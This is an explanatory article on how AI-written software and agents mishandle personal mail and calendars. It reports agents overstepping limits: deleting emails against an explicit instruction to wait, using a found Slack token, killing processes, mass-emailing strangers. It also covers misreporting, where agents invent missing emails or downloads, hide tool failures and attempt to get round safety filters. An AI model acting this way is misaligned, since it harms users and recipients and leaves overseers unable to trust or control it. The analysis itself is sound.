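# When software written by a language model mishandles personal data: unwanted emails, misreported inboxes and how to contain them

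## Software written at the moment of use, and how it reaches personal data

Generated software is a program, script or interface that a language model writes at a user's request, and that usually runs without a programmer having read it. A language model is a system, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that produces text in response to text. It can write programs because they are also text, made up of instructions in languages such as JavaScript or Kotlin that a computer carries out exactly as written. The user describes the result in plain English, the model writes the code, and a browser or phone runs it, sometimes only a minute or two later. The user doesn't need to look at the code, and most users could not judge it if they did.

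Ordinary software takes longer to reach people. A team writes one mail program for millions of users, tests it and fixes it as complaints arrive, so most faults have already affected somebody else. A generated program may have only one user, and its first real test may be on that user's own mailbox. It can go wrong in two ways even when nobody means harm. It can take an unintended action, which is a lasting change that the user did not ask for and would not have approved, such as sending a message to the wrong person. It can also give a false report, which is a display or message that misstates the user's data or what the software has done. An attacker can cause either problem through prompt injection, which means planting text in an email or web page so that a model reading it follows the text as if it were the user's instruction. Errors that involve no attacker are more common, though.

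A tenant might type, "a page that shows unread mail from my landlord, Lee, with a button that replies and archives". What happens next depends on the kind of system that receives the request.

### Four forms of generated software

In the most radical arrangement, there is no lasting program, and the model draws each screen afresh. *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025) describes a Google research prototype that imitates a computer desktop this way. Before each screen, the model receives a fixed set of rules about style and layout and a short structured record of the user's last action. If the user presses "Save Note" in the notepad, that record holds the button's name, the app it belongs to and the text of the note. The model then writes the next screen in HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser displays it as it arrives.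 The folders have no fixed contents, so opening the same one twice could show entirely different files. An optional cache keeps the screens already drawn, but only for that session.

The prototype isn't connected to any real account, so a click in it has no side effect, meaning a lasting change outside the program such as a sent message or a deleted file. The danger is that it could report actions that never happened. After a user presses "Save Note", the next screen will most likely show the note as saved, whether or not anything has stored it. Our tenant would probably see believable mail from an invented Lee, then a screen with the word "Sent" on it. Anyone investigating afterwards would find at most some stored screens and no program to examine. Shin and colleagues suggest a version for Google Calendar, in which generated buttons would offer alternative meeting times, but they did not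 build it.

Google's Generative UI (user interface) writes a short-lived program, a web page made for one question. Google released it as an experiment in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, a part of Google Search (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025, *Generative UI*). Asked to explain fractals, for example, the system produces a page with sliders and drawings that the reader can manipulate. Its data come from web search, generated images and what the model learned in training. Automatic repair steps then fix common faults, such as references to icons that do not exist, and the browser runs the result. The code can be inspected while the page is open, but the next question produces a new page with new code.

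The system can cause few side effects because its tools only search and make images. An early version of its instructions also told the model not to store data in the browser and to remove any control that had no working function. The second rule is directly relevant to the tenant's reply button, but it is only an instruction, which the model may not follow.

In *Generative UI*, the research paper behind the product, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) measured how much people liked the generated pages. They drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, removed eight as possibly nonsensical or sensitive, and chose another 100 information-seeking prompts themselves. For each prompt, they compared the generated page with a website built by a hired developer, the top Google result, plain text, and markdown, the lightly formatted text that chatbots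 normally return. Two raters compared each pair and chose left, right or neutral. The developers charged $100 to $130 per site and spent about three to five hours on each.

Raters preferred the generated page to markdown in 82.8% of comparisons on the LMArena prompts and 90.5% on the information-seeking prompts. Against the developers' sites, it won 35.3% and lost 50.0% of comparisons on the LMArena prompts, and won 30.0% and lost 55.5% on the information-seeking prompts. The paper's summary counts ties as well as wins when it describes the pages as "at least comparable" to expert work in half of cases. Raters saw finished pages and did not have to wait for them to be generated.

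None of this tested actions on accounts. The 100 information-seeking prompts range from "History of tea" to "is 897 prime?", and none concerns a mailbox, a calendar or a change to anybody's data. The system also had no tool that could reach a mailbox. Leviathan and colleagues recorded no output errors with Google's newer models, compared with 29% for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash on the LMArena prompts, but they warn that the code can still occasionally contain errors. A faulty slider in a lesson on fractals does the reader very little harm. The figures are good evidence that people like generated interfaces, but they don't show whether a generated reply button would reply to the right person.

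Language models can also write apps that the user keeps. In Google AI Studio, a website for building software with Google's models, the user describes an app and a coding agent writes the whole project. Google's guide to Android apps explains how to try the app on a simulated phone, install it on a real one by cable, and view, edit or download the code. According to The Decoder's May 2026 report *Google tests the app market version of the SaaSpocalypse*, such apps suit needs too small or too personal for a public product, like a packing list for one holiday. Apple is stricter, and has blocked updates to some apps that generate other apps, under a rule against running code that changes what an app does.

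A kept app gets its data from what the user enters, from the phone's sensors or from online services. Side effects can occur when the user presses a button or when code runs automatically as the app starts. The code remains afterwards and a competent reader could check it line by line, but the person who asked for the app seldom has the skill to do so. Cao, Jiang and Xia (2025), in *Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model*, call the relationship between prompt and code opaque and point out that revising an app by prompt may produce code that departs from the previous version. A tenant who tests a page on Monday and asks for a larger font on Tuesday may need to test the whole page again.

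An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with no fixed program, and it may not write any program itself. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests from a model or program for another service to do something, such as list or send mail. The model writes a request, for instance "search mail, sender Lee, unread only". The software around it passes the request to the mail service and returns the answer as text, and the model then writes another request or replies to the user. Some agents also write short scripts, run them and discard them. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) describes an agent that can run its own code, connect to Gmail and create temporary "sub-agents" for jobs lasting several days.

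An agent gets its data from the results of its tool calls, and any call that can change something can cause a side effect without anyone clicking. The agent leaves behind a record of its steps rather than a program. Anthropic explains in *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page for its Claude assistant, that answers cite the emails and events behind them and that it keeps the retrieved data with the chat. Such a record can show how the agent handled a request, but not how it will handle the same request next time, because the model chooses its steps anew.

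### Which products reach mail and calendars

By late 2026 several products had connected generated software to real accounts, to different degrees. Web apps built in AI Studio go furthest. Google lists Gmail among their connections, with the description "Read, send, and manage email content", and also lets them create and manage calendar events. One of its sample prompts asks for a dashboard that summarises unread Gmail messages, which is the tenant's page without the button. Another asks for an app that reads the calendar and drafts a preparatory email for each meeting. Android apps built in AI Studio lack these connections, which Google restricts to web apps.

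Claude can make what Anthropic calls artifacts, which range from documents to small interactive tools. According to Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, these can read from and write to connected apps such as Asana, Google Calendar and Slack. The user approves a list of apps and tools the first time, and that approval applies to later uses. Artifacts cannot use tools that need approval for every action. This may well prevent them from sending email through Gmail, since Claude by default asks before each message, but Anthropic's examples do not make this clear. Anthropic also describes web pages, published by its programming tool Claude Code, with buttons that post a message or update a record using the account of whoever presses them.

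Google's Create My Widget builds small home-screen panels from a user's description, mainly to display information. *Widget su misura con Gemini*, Punto Informatico's Italian report on the feature's announcement in May 2026, explains that the panels can draw on Gmail and Calendar. In Google's demonstration, a single panel showed flight details, hotel times and restaurant bookings for a family reunion in Berlin. Snyder (2026) reported in *I built these 5 widgets with Create My Widget* that the feature reached Google's laptops in October and began to reach its Pixel phones in November, and that users choose whether to give it access to their account data. A panel that can only read data cannot send unwanted emails, but it can still show wrong information, such as an incorrect departure time.

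Agents have the widest powers. Claude could at first only search and summarise Gmail, but by August 2026 it could also send, reply to and forward emails, as Tom's Guide reported in *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. It can also create, change and delete calendar events. It asks for approval by default, except in a setting called Auto mode, where an automated check looks for risky actions. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss some. Google's Gemini Spark can write and send emails, and keeps working after the user has locked the phone, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*. Google has also been making such tools available to more people. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Woodward (2026) announced that Tasks in Gemini had become free in six countries, with deeper links to Google's mail and office programs.

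### From the prompt to the sent message

Suppose the tenant asks for this as a web app in AI Studio. The request gives no address for Lee, who may write from a personal account, from a letting agency or from both, and the mailbox may hold mail from another Lee. "Replies" doesn't specify who writes the reply, or whether it also goes to everyone copied on the original. "Archives" could mean one message or the whole conversation. A human assistant would know some of this and ask about the rest. The model may generate the code without any clarifying questions, and the code has to implement one choice for each of these points.

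The code might search Gmail for "from:lee is:unread", which can return emails from a colleague named Lee and miss those from the letting agency. If the landlord is the only Lee with unread mail, the page looks right, so the tenant would not find the mistake in a quick trial.

Before the app can fetch anything, the tenant has to approve the permissions listed in a "Sign in with Google" window. Google then issues an access token, a credential that lets software act on an account in the user's name. Each token has a scope, the set of operations it allows, such as reading mail but not sending it. The reply button needs permission to send, which isn't limited to particular recipients. If the app misidentifies Lee, the token still lets it email the wrong person. Products differ in where they keep the token. With Claude Code's published pages, Anthropic makes the calls on the page's behalf, so the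 page never holds the token. This protects the token but doesn't correct a wrong address.

The app now requests the messages from Gmail. Mail services commonly return long lists in batches, and code that reads only the first batch will undercount. The request can also fail, perhaps because the token has expired, and code that treats a failure as an empty list will report that Lee has written nothing. Anthropic documents a similar fault in Claude Code's pages. If a page calls a tool by a name that the connected service does not offer, that part of the page stays empty for every viewer. Newer versions of Claude Code compare the names before publishing, warn about mismatches and block publication if none of them match. A false "No unread mail" is harder to notice than a blank space because it looks like a valid answer.

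Even when a response is correct, the generated code that processes it can show the tenant one message's text under another's sender. If the app also uses a model to summarise each message, the summary can leave out the deadline in Lee's second paragraph. The list may also be old, because a reopened Claude Code page shows responses saved in the browser from the last visit until new ones arrive.

When the tenant clicks the button, the page runs whatever code the model attached to it. If that code identifies a message by its place in the list, and the list has changed since it appeared, the reply goes to the wrong message. A second click may send a second reply. If the app composes the reply after the click, the tenant may never see the wording before it is sent. Replying and archiving are also separate requests to Gmail, and either can fail alone. If the reply fails and the archiving succeeds,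 Lee's message leaves the inbox unanswered, but the page may still show "Replied" because its code changes the label at the click without waiting for Gmail to confirm. If a reply is sent with a mistake in it, fixing the app will not remove it from the recipient's mailbox.

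## Unintended actions: emails sent, deleted or misdirected

When the tenant's page sends its reply to the wrong Lee, the action is unintended, because the tenant would have refused to send the email if the page had shown the address first.

A crash usually does less harm because the program stops changing things. It can still cause an unintended action. For example, the page might crash before recording that it sent Lee a reply, then send the reply again when it reopens. A tenant who uses the software to send Lee two hundred abusive emails also harms Lee, but this is misuse rather than an unintended action, because the software worked as requested.

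Prompt injection and error can produce the same email, but prompt injection requires an attacker. Suppose an ordinary message from Lee ends with "please delete this once you've read it", and a model sorting the mailbox deletes it. Lee meant the request for the tenant and intended no harm, so this is an error, although a defence against planted instructions might also have prevented the deletion.

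Unintended actions fall into four kinds. The software may act without approval on a decision the user had reserved, or act on the wrong object, such as a person, message or date. It may also act on invented information or do more than the user asked. One email can belong to several kinds, but the distinction matters when choosing a defence. Asking "Send this reply?" would have stopped many actions that lacked approval, but it does little about a wrong address that the user cannot see.

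The documented cases below all involve agents. Generated programs share some of their weaknesses and escape others.

### Acting without approval

The best-known case comes from Summer Yue, who works at Meta on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. She ran an agent, OpenClaw, on her own Mac mini with access to her email. After it had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox", she pointed it at her real one. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told it to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to".

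The agent started moving messages to the trash in bulk. Yue's screenshots show her repeatedly telling it to stop while it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down all the processes there. She described the episode on X on 23 February 2026.

By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its own message afterwards. Neither Hindustan Times nor Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports whether she got them all back. Archived messages stay in the mailbox, and mail services usually keep trashed ones for a while, so the permanent loss may have been small. Yue might have agreed to many of the deletions if she had seen a list. They still count as unintended, because she had ruled out any change until she had seen one.

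It is less clear why this happened. Yue blamed context compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a model's working text with a shorter summary when that text grows too long. She wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction got lost. Another user suspected standing instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted all of those she could find, but might have missed something.

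The agent's own explanation doesn't settle whether Yue was right that her instruction to wait had disappeared. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did, and that it had broken the rule. But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the model could have given the same answer even if no trace of the original remained. The agent also apologised, promised not to do it again and wrote a new rule into its memory file. Like her first instruction, that rule is text that the model has to read and follow.

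A generated script that runs as fixed code has no conversation to compact, so it cannot lose a rule halfway through. If the code waits for a click before deleting anything, it will wait every time. The danger is that the model leaves out this confirmation step when it writes the script. A user who asks for "a script that finds old newsletters I could delete" may get one that deletes them on its first run, and it could finish before the user has read any output.

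### Acting on the wrong object

The tenant's page can go wrong in a more ordinary way if the model writes code that fetches all unread mail and keeps every message whose sender's name contains "lee", ignoring capitalization. In JavaScript the test might be `sender.toLowerCase().includes("lee")`. This matches Lee, but also a colleague named Ashlee, and would match any Kathleen or Colleen.

On Monday, the page works because only Lee, the landlord, has written. On Tuesday, Ashlee emails the tenant to ask them to cover a shift. The page shows the first few words of her message, now the newest, under the heading "Latest from Lee", without an address. The tenant assumes Lee has finally written about the boiler, types a reply saying that part of the rent will stay unpaid until the repair is done, and clicks. This sends the reply to Ashlee and archives her message. The tenant believes the warning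 has reached Lee, who has received nothing.

The code ran as written and Gmail delivered the message to a valid address, so the computer detected no failure. The page would also repeat the mistake each time Ashlee wrote, whereas an agent handling the same request might choose the right person one day and the wrong one the next. Code that behaves the same way every time is easier to repair once somebody finds the fault, but by then several replies may have gone to the wrong person.

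A program can act on the wrong item as well as the wrong person. If asked to cancel a flat viewing, it may delete the wrong one of two calendar events called "Viewing", or the right event in the wrong week.

None of the main cases in this section involves a misdirected reply, but that is poor evidence that such errors are rare, because they look just like human mistakes. The recipient would probably assume that the tenant had clicked the wrong name, and the tenant might assume so too.

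### Acting on invented information

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, reporting what the model can do and how it behaved in testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests in which the model worked as an agent, operating a computer through its screen. The testers had altered the computers so that the intended solution was impossible.

One task was to forward an email that was not in the inbox. Instead of telling the user it was missing, Opus 4.6 "would sometimes write and send the email itself based on hallucinated information", meaning information it had made up. Another task was to tag an issue, an entry in a list of software faults, in a repository that did not exist. The model created the repository and the issue, then tagged the issue.

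The invented email is worse than an ordinary mistake in a message because forwarding implies that an original exists. If the tenant asked an agent to forward a housing adviser the email in which Lee promised to repair the boiler, and Lee had never made that promise, the adviser might receive one written by the model. The tenant could then rely on it in a dispute, and Lee would reasonably call it a forgery.

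Anthropic reports that, unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 often resorted to unapproved workarounds in these impossible tasks, even when its instructions discouraged them. The forwarded email appeared under at least one version of the instructions, but Anthropic does not specify which. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model describes unauthorised emails as rare. Both descriptions can be true, since workarounds in general may be common while invented emails are not. Neither gives the chance that an everyday request to forward an email will go wrong, because in everyday requests the email usually exists.

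Anthropic attributes this behaviour to the model being too eager to complete the task, and found no sign of a hidden aim. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to use blatant shortcuts that the testers had planted, such as login credentials it could take without asking. This supports Anthropic's explanation, because a general disregard for rules would probably have increased both behaviours.

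Later results are better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes a similar test with impossible tasks. Opus 4.8 overstepped less than every earlier Claude model, whichever instructions it received, and telling it not to overstep reduced the behaviour further. Anthropic had found that such instructions made no difference to Opus 4.6 in screen-based work. This is good evidence that Claude has improved at handling impossible tasks, but weaker evidence about invented emails, because Anthropic illustrates the newer test with a missing software issue. In both cases, Anthropic was also testing its own models.

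Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that monitoring of the model's real work inside the company caught occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). This figure is not comparable with the results on impossible tasks, because a long job may involve hundreds of completions, most of which offer no occasion to break a rule. An invented email sent from an account the model was allowed to use also might not count as either kind of attempt.

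Generated code that doesn't call a model when it runs is less prone to this kind of error. If a program looks for an email and finds none, it has nothing to forward and will normally stop or show an error. The risk returns when the app calls a model to write its messages, as a page that drafts replies would. The error can also enter when a model writes the code. The tenant never gave Lee's address, so the model may make up a plausible one that belongs to a stranger.

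### Doing more than was asked

Anthropic's staff also saw agents overstep during everyday work with trial versions of Opus 4.6. In one case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found an access token for Slack, a workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running, and used an employee's Slack account to ask a help bot a question in a public channel. The employee had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but had not asked it to post anything in their name.

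Two other incidents involved lost work. In one, the model suspected that a process it had started was broken, and it shut down every process belonging to the user on that system. In the other, it wiped out changes that a user had already made to a code repository. In both cases the original task was legitimate, but the model went beyond it. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing these accounts of its own product, which makes them more credible than most.

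A much larger case began on 22 December 2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies pursue a shared goal, using their own computers and email accounts. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, reproduces the instructions in *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). The instructions, which did not mention email, were for ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

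The page also has a day-by-day story written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI Digest warns may contain errors. According to the story, one agent sent 11 thank-you emails to software developers on the first day, and another sent 24. One agent found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on the code-sharing site GitHub reveals the author's email address, even if their profile hides it. By Christmas Day the count of "acts" had reached 157, and the recipients included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. AI Digest puts the total number of emails in the hundreds.

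Models from more than one company sent such emails. Claude agents sent many of them, but the programmer Simon Willison went through the experiment's public replay and found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had sent a similar note to the Carpentries, an educational charity.

The agents had drawn up a procedure called "Law M" to prove that each email had gone out. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* lists its steps, which included looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checking the Sent folder. The procedure guarded against claiming to have sent an email that never left, but it couldn't establish whether the recipient was pleased, which was the condition the organisers had set. By Christmas Day the agents had one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

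Other recipients were angry. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, complained in a widely shared post. Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, replied that spamming people was not an act of kindness and asked the agents to discuss the subject. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." On 26 December the organisers forbade the agents to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and soon afterwards they also barred the agents from posting comments or proposing code changes on GitHub.

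The agent deleted no messages in this case, but it took up some of the recipients' time and emailed at least one of them, Pike, at an address it had found in code records. A generated program could cause the same nuisance by simpler means. If the tenant asks for a button that thanks "everyone who helped with the move", the code might collect every address in the relevant conversations, including those of the removal firm's accounts department and a neighbour who had complained about the noise.

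### When the order was vague

It is debatable whether the thank-you emails were unintended. The organisers had asked for as many acts of kindness as possible, and thanking people by email is an obvious way to be kind using a computer.

Suppose the tenant tells a generated tool to "clear out my old emails", and it archives everything more than a year old, including the messages in which Lee agreed to return the deposit. The tenant is dismayed, even though a year is a fair reading of "old" and archiving is a gentler way to clear out a mailbox than deleting.

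Under this definition, a change is unintended if the tenant would have refused it after seeing a full list of changes just before the tool made them. If the tenant would have replied "fine, but leave the deposit emails", then only archiving the deposit emails was unintended. A well-made program can follow a reasonable reading of a request and still take an unintended action.

The test is what the user would have decided at that moment, with the knowledge they had then, so later regret alone doesn't make an action a software error. A tenant who would have accepted the whole list of deletions, but misses one of the emails a month later, has changed their mind.

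An objection that is harder to answer is that nobody can observe what a person would have approved, and after some damage almost everyone believes they would have refused. The best evidence therefore comes from before the damage, such as the wording of the request or the changes the user had approved earlier. Yue's case is easy to judge because she had refused in writing. The tenant's case depends on what the tenant says afterwards, which a sceptic could fairly doubt.

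AI Village lies somewhere between the two. The organisers asked for volume, supplied the email accounts and let the agents work almost unsupervised for several days. But they had also said that an act counted only if the recipient confirmed it, and the agents kept sending emails when hardly any confirmations came. The later ban on unsolicited email followed the complaints, so it is weak evidence of what the organisers would have decided on 22 December. Gizmodo quotes the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith acknowledging that Pike had "a strong negative experience" while defending the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. The first few emails look like a reasonable interpretation of loose instructions. The campaign that followed is harder to defend that way, because by then the agents had good reason to think that their emails did not meet the organisers' condition.

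The definition also considers only the user, not the people who received these emails, who had no say. If the organisers had read and approved every message, none of the emails would have been an unintended action, yet Pike would presumably have been just as annoyed. Email specialists disagree about whether such mail is spam. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, defines spam as bulk email sent without permission, and Andrew Bonar of emailexpert points out that these emails plainly qualify. He accepts that the answer is more open to dispute under the approach of M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging abuse, because it concentrates on deceptive methods.

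### The alleged email to the FBI

On 20 September 2026, Katie Miller shared screenshots on X of a Reddit discussion about a user who was supposedly "freaking out" because ChatGPT had emailed the FBI without being asked. Her post had more than 8.2 million views two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT stating that it searched the user's connected Gmail account and sent the message. If the story is true, ChatGPT was acting as an agent through a mail connection and sent the email without approval.

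Nobody has yet shown that ChatGPT emailed the FBI without a user's consent. IBTimes UK reports that the screenshots are unverified and that no independent evidence confirms any email was sent. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) also presents the story as one user's claim. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly by early October.

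The chatbot's apparent admission adds little evidence, because a language model can write that it has sent an email when it hasn't. The FBI may therefore have received nothing. The user may also have approved the message and forgotten it, or somebody may have altered the screenshots. The email in the account's Sent folder, together with ChatGPT's record of the tool call, would be strong evidence that ChatGPT sent it. A record of the full conversation would show whether the user had asked for it.

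Yue's account is stronger, though it also depends largely on one person's posts. She told it under her own name, published her exact instruction, and admitted to a "rookie mistake" in her own field. The anonymous Reddit story has none of this support. It may be accurate, but for now it is evidence that people readily believe such things about ChatGPT.

### Why the cases give no rate

One reliable case is enough to show that a failure can happen. After Yue's experience, nobody can safely assume that an agent that can delete mail will wait when told to. Anthropic's case of the missing email shows that an agent may also carry on when it cannot find what it needs.

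It is hard to tell from news reports how often unintended actions happen, because the reports cover some of the cases but almost never give the number of requests. The rate is the number of unintended actions divided by the number of requests that could have led to one. Ten reported cases would be a rate of 1% if they came from a thousand requests, and 0.00001% if they came from a hundred million.

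They aren't a fair sample of the cases either. Yue's story spread partly because a safety researcher had lost control of her own agent, and the thank-you emails became news because famous programmers received them. Ashlee's odd message about a boiler would not interest a newspaper. Many errors are never reported because the user doesn't know about them, as when an email is archived without the user noticing.

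Even a developer with full access to its own systems can be slow to find out what its agents have done. *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, covers OpenAI's admission that its agents mistakenly posted 53 of its users' images on image-sharing sites. The images came from people who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The agents posted them before the company strengthened its research environment's safeguards in August 2026. OpenAI expects its review of the agents' past activity to take months. Ordinary users, who rarely keep or read records of what their agents do, must miss much more.

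Public lists of incidents can also overstate harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. One entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), has a title that says messages are being sent, but its AI-written summary describes a flaw that "enables" ChatGPT to send them without approval. The summary identifies no user, recipient or message. The monitor still classes the entry as an incident that has already caused harm, although it may describe only a weakness. Anyone counting entries would give it the same weight as the loss of hundreds of emails from Yue's inbox.

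Reliably estimating the rate of unintended actions would require a large random sample of ordinary requests and someone to check whether the changes to the mailbox after each one matched what the user wanted.

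## False reports: interfaces that misstate the inbox or their own work

Software's own account of what it did to a mailbox may be wrong, so anyone who wants to know has to check the mailbox itself. A report can be false even if nobody intended to deceive and the code ran without an error. For example, an interface that lists the newest 100 of 340 unread messages makes a false report if it labels the list "100 unread" instead of "the 100 newest unread messages".

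False reports have at least five sources. The program may fetch only part of the data, show an old copy, or still show invented examples left over from development. A model may summarise a message wrongly, or the software may report an action as done when it wasn't.

### Incomplete retrieval

Suppose the tenant's inbox holds 340 unread messages and the generated page should show the total. Gmail returns long lists in pages. According to Google's *Method*, the reference entry for the request that lists messages, a program gets up to 100 messages at a time by default and can ask for at most 500. If more remain, the response includes a field named `nextPageToken`, and the program has to send that token back to get the next page. A careless program ignores it:

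```
page = listMessages("in:inbox is:unread")
show(count(page.messages) + " unread")
```

This makes one request, receives 100 messages and displays "100 unread". The program needs a loop that continues until Gmail stops returning a token:

```
total = 0
token = none
repeat
    page  = listMessages("in:inbox is:unread", token)
    total = total + count(page.messages)
    token = page.nextPageToken
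until token is none
show(total + " unread")
```

The corrected program makes four requests, which return 100, 100, 100 and 40 messages, and displays "340 unread". Testing on a mailbox with fewer than 100 unread messages would not reveal a difference between the two versions.

The 240 missing messages are the oldest, because Gmail lists the newest first, as Google's *List Gmail messages* explains. An email from Lee that has sat unread for three weeks is the kind of message the careless program would miss. A total of exactly 100 might make the tenant suspicious, but a wrong count is harder to notice if the program fetches one page and then picks out Lee's messages. The screen might show "2 from Lee" when there are five.

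Raising the page size to 500 would give the right total for this inbox, but the error would return once the inbox held more than 500 unread messages. Gmail also returns a total result count, but Google describes it as an estimate.

Google's guide contains an example of this fault, a sample program that Google says "handles pagination to retrieve all messages matching the query". The code makes a single list request and never reads `nextPageToken`, so in a large inbox it would list only the newest 100 messages. It also prints each message's snippet, a short extract from the text, under the label "Subject". A programmer learning from the guide might notice both mistakes, but a model that has learned from samples like this one could repeat them in a page whose user never reads the code. It is unknown whether this sample has had that effect.

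### Stale data

A page can fetch everything correctly and still be wrong ten minutes later. Programs often keep a copy of the mail because downloading all of it every time is slow. Google's *Gmail API . users . history* describes a request that a program can use to update its copy by getting every change since a numbered point in the mailbox's history. But these numbers expire, as Nylas, which sells its own service for connecting to mail, points out.

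Once the number has expired, the program has to copy the mailbox again. If the generated code treats Gmail's error as "no changes", the tenant's page will still show Monday's mail on Thursday, and an email from Lee rescheduling the boiler inspection will never appear. Displaying the time of the last update helps only if the program uses the time of the last successful fetch. If the code updates the time at every attempt, the page would show "Updated 14:05" above Monday's mail even though the latest fetch failed.

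Old or damaged data can also mislead a model that reads it for the user. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 requests for exact values held in fictional systems, such as an account balance or the status of a flight. The model had to call a tool, which always returned an unusable result. Their main figures come from giving Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer, with instructions like those a business might give it.

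An answer counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the result did not support, or invented a reason for withholding one. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers. When the tool reported "ok" but returned unusable data, the rate of dishonest answers was 18.6% for outdated or expired data, 23.3% for corrupted values and 45.3% where "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

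The rate was only 3.5% when the result broke off before the value, but this is weak evidence about the inbox count, because a broken-off result visibly lacks the answer. Gmail's first 100 messages look like a complete list to anyone who doesn't check for a next-page token.

Across all versions of the experiment, Sethi and colleagues found only one response in 5,111 in which the model passed on a doubtful value with a warning. But when they told the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%.

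The exact rates may not apply to current products, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is no longer a leading model and a larger model from the same family graded the answers. The difference between reported and unreported errors is more useful, because it suggests that generated code should report failures to the model or user instead of replacing them with an empty list or an old value.

### Placeholder data left in place

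A model that builds an app before it has access to a real account often fills the screen with invented data so that the user can judge the layout. This is harmless as long as the user knows the data is invented and real data later replaces all of it.

RevenueCat, a company whose tools manage app subscriptions, published a first-hand account by an author who could not code and began building a phone app called OnTimer in November 2025. The app was meant to sound alarms before meetings, because alarms are harder to ignore than ordinary calendar notifications. Supervibes, a tool that writes phone apps from descriptions, produced a first version with fake calendar entries, which the author accepted as a starting point. It also put a sync icon on the home screen with the label "Auto-syncs every 15 minutes", although the app had no such function.

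The author spent about a week connecting real calendars and was delighted when the test phone sounded an alarm for a real meeting. A trial release through TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing unfinished apps, then revealed that the alarms did not work when the app was in the background. Without automatic syncing, the app also could not ensure, as promised, that users would never be late.

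Invented meetings are fairly easy to spot, because people know roughly what is in their own calendars. Users can't see syncing happen, so the author had no reason to question a label about it. The author found it nearly impossible to tell which parts of the app worked and which were only "a convincing visual". This is one person's story on the blog of a company that sells to app developers, but it concerns a generated program rather than an agent.

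Placeholder data is more dangerous when the code uses it as a fallback. The tenant's page might display sample messages whenever a request to Gmail fails, so that the layout never looks broken. The page could work for weeks until the access token expires, and then show a friendly note from Lee that a model invented during development.

Agents can make up missing material as they work, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did when it could not find an email. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents based on 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. When the tool for reading files was broken, agents failed to report the problem in between 27.5% (GPT-4.1) and 97.5% (Kimi-k2) of cases. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves, saved it as if it were the download and reported success.

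Those models date from 2025, and some tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which left little room to report a failure. Generated programs often have the same limitation. If the tenant's page has a box for Lee's latest message but no way to show "message unavailable", the model that fills the box is similarly pushed to put something in it.

### Wrong summaries

Apple's notification summaries are probably the best-known case of software changing the meaning of a message by shortening it. The feature combines several notifications from one app into a single sentence, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) explains. In December 2024 it condensed three BBC News alerts into a line, reproduced in full by T3, that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer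 UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The BBC complained only about that first item. The other two, about Syria and South Korea, probably made the line look more trustworthy.

Willison (2024) recorded a similar error, in which a summary wrongly shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison understood that a small model running on the phone wrote these summaries, so larger models may make fewer such mistakes.

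In January 2025 Apple temporarily withdrew the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Other apps kept their summaries, which appeared in italics. The italics show that a model wrote the text, but not whether the summary is right.

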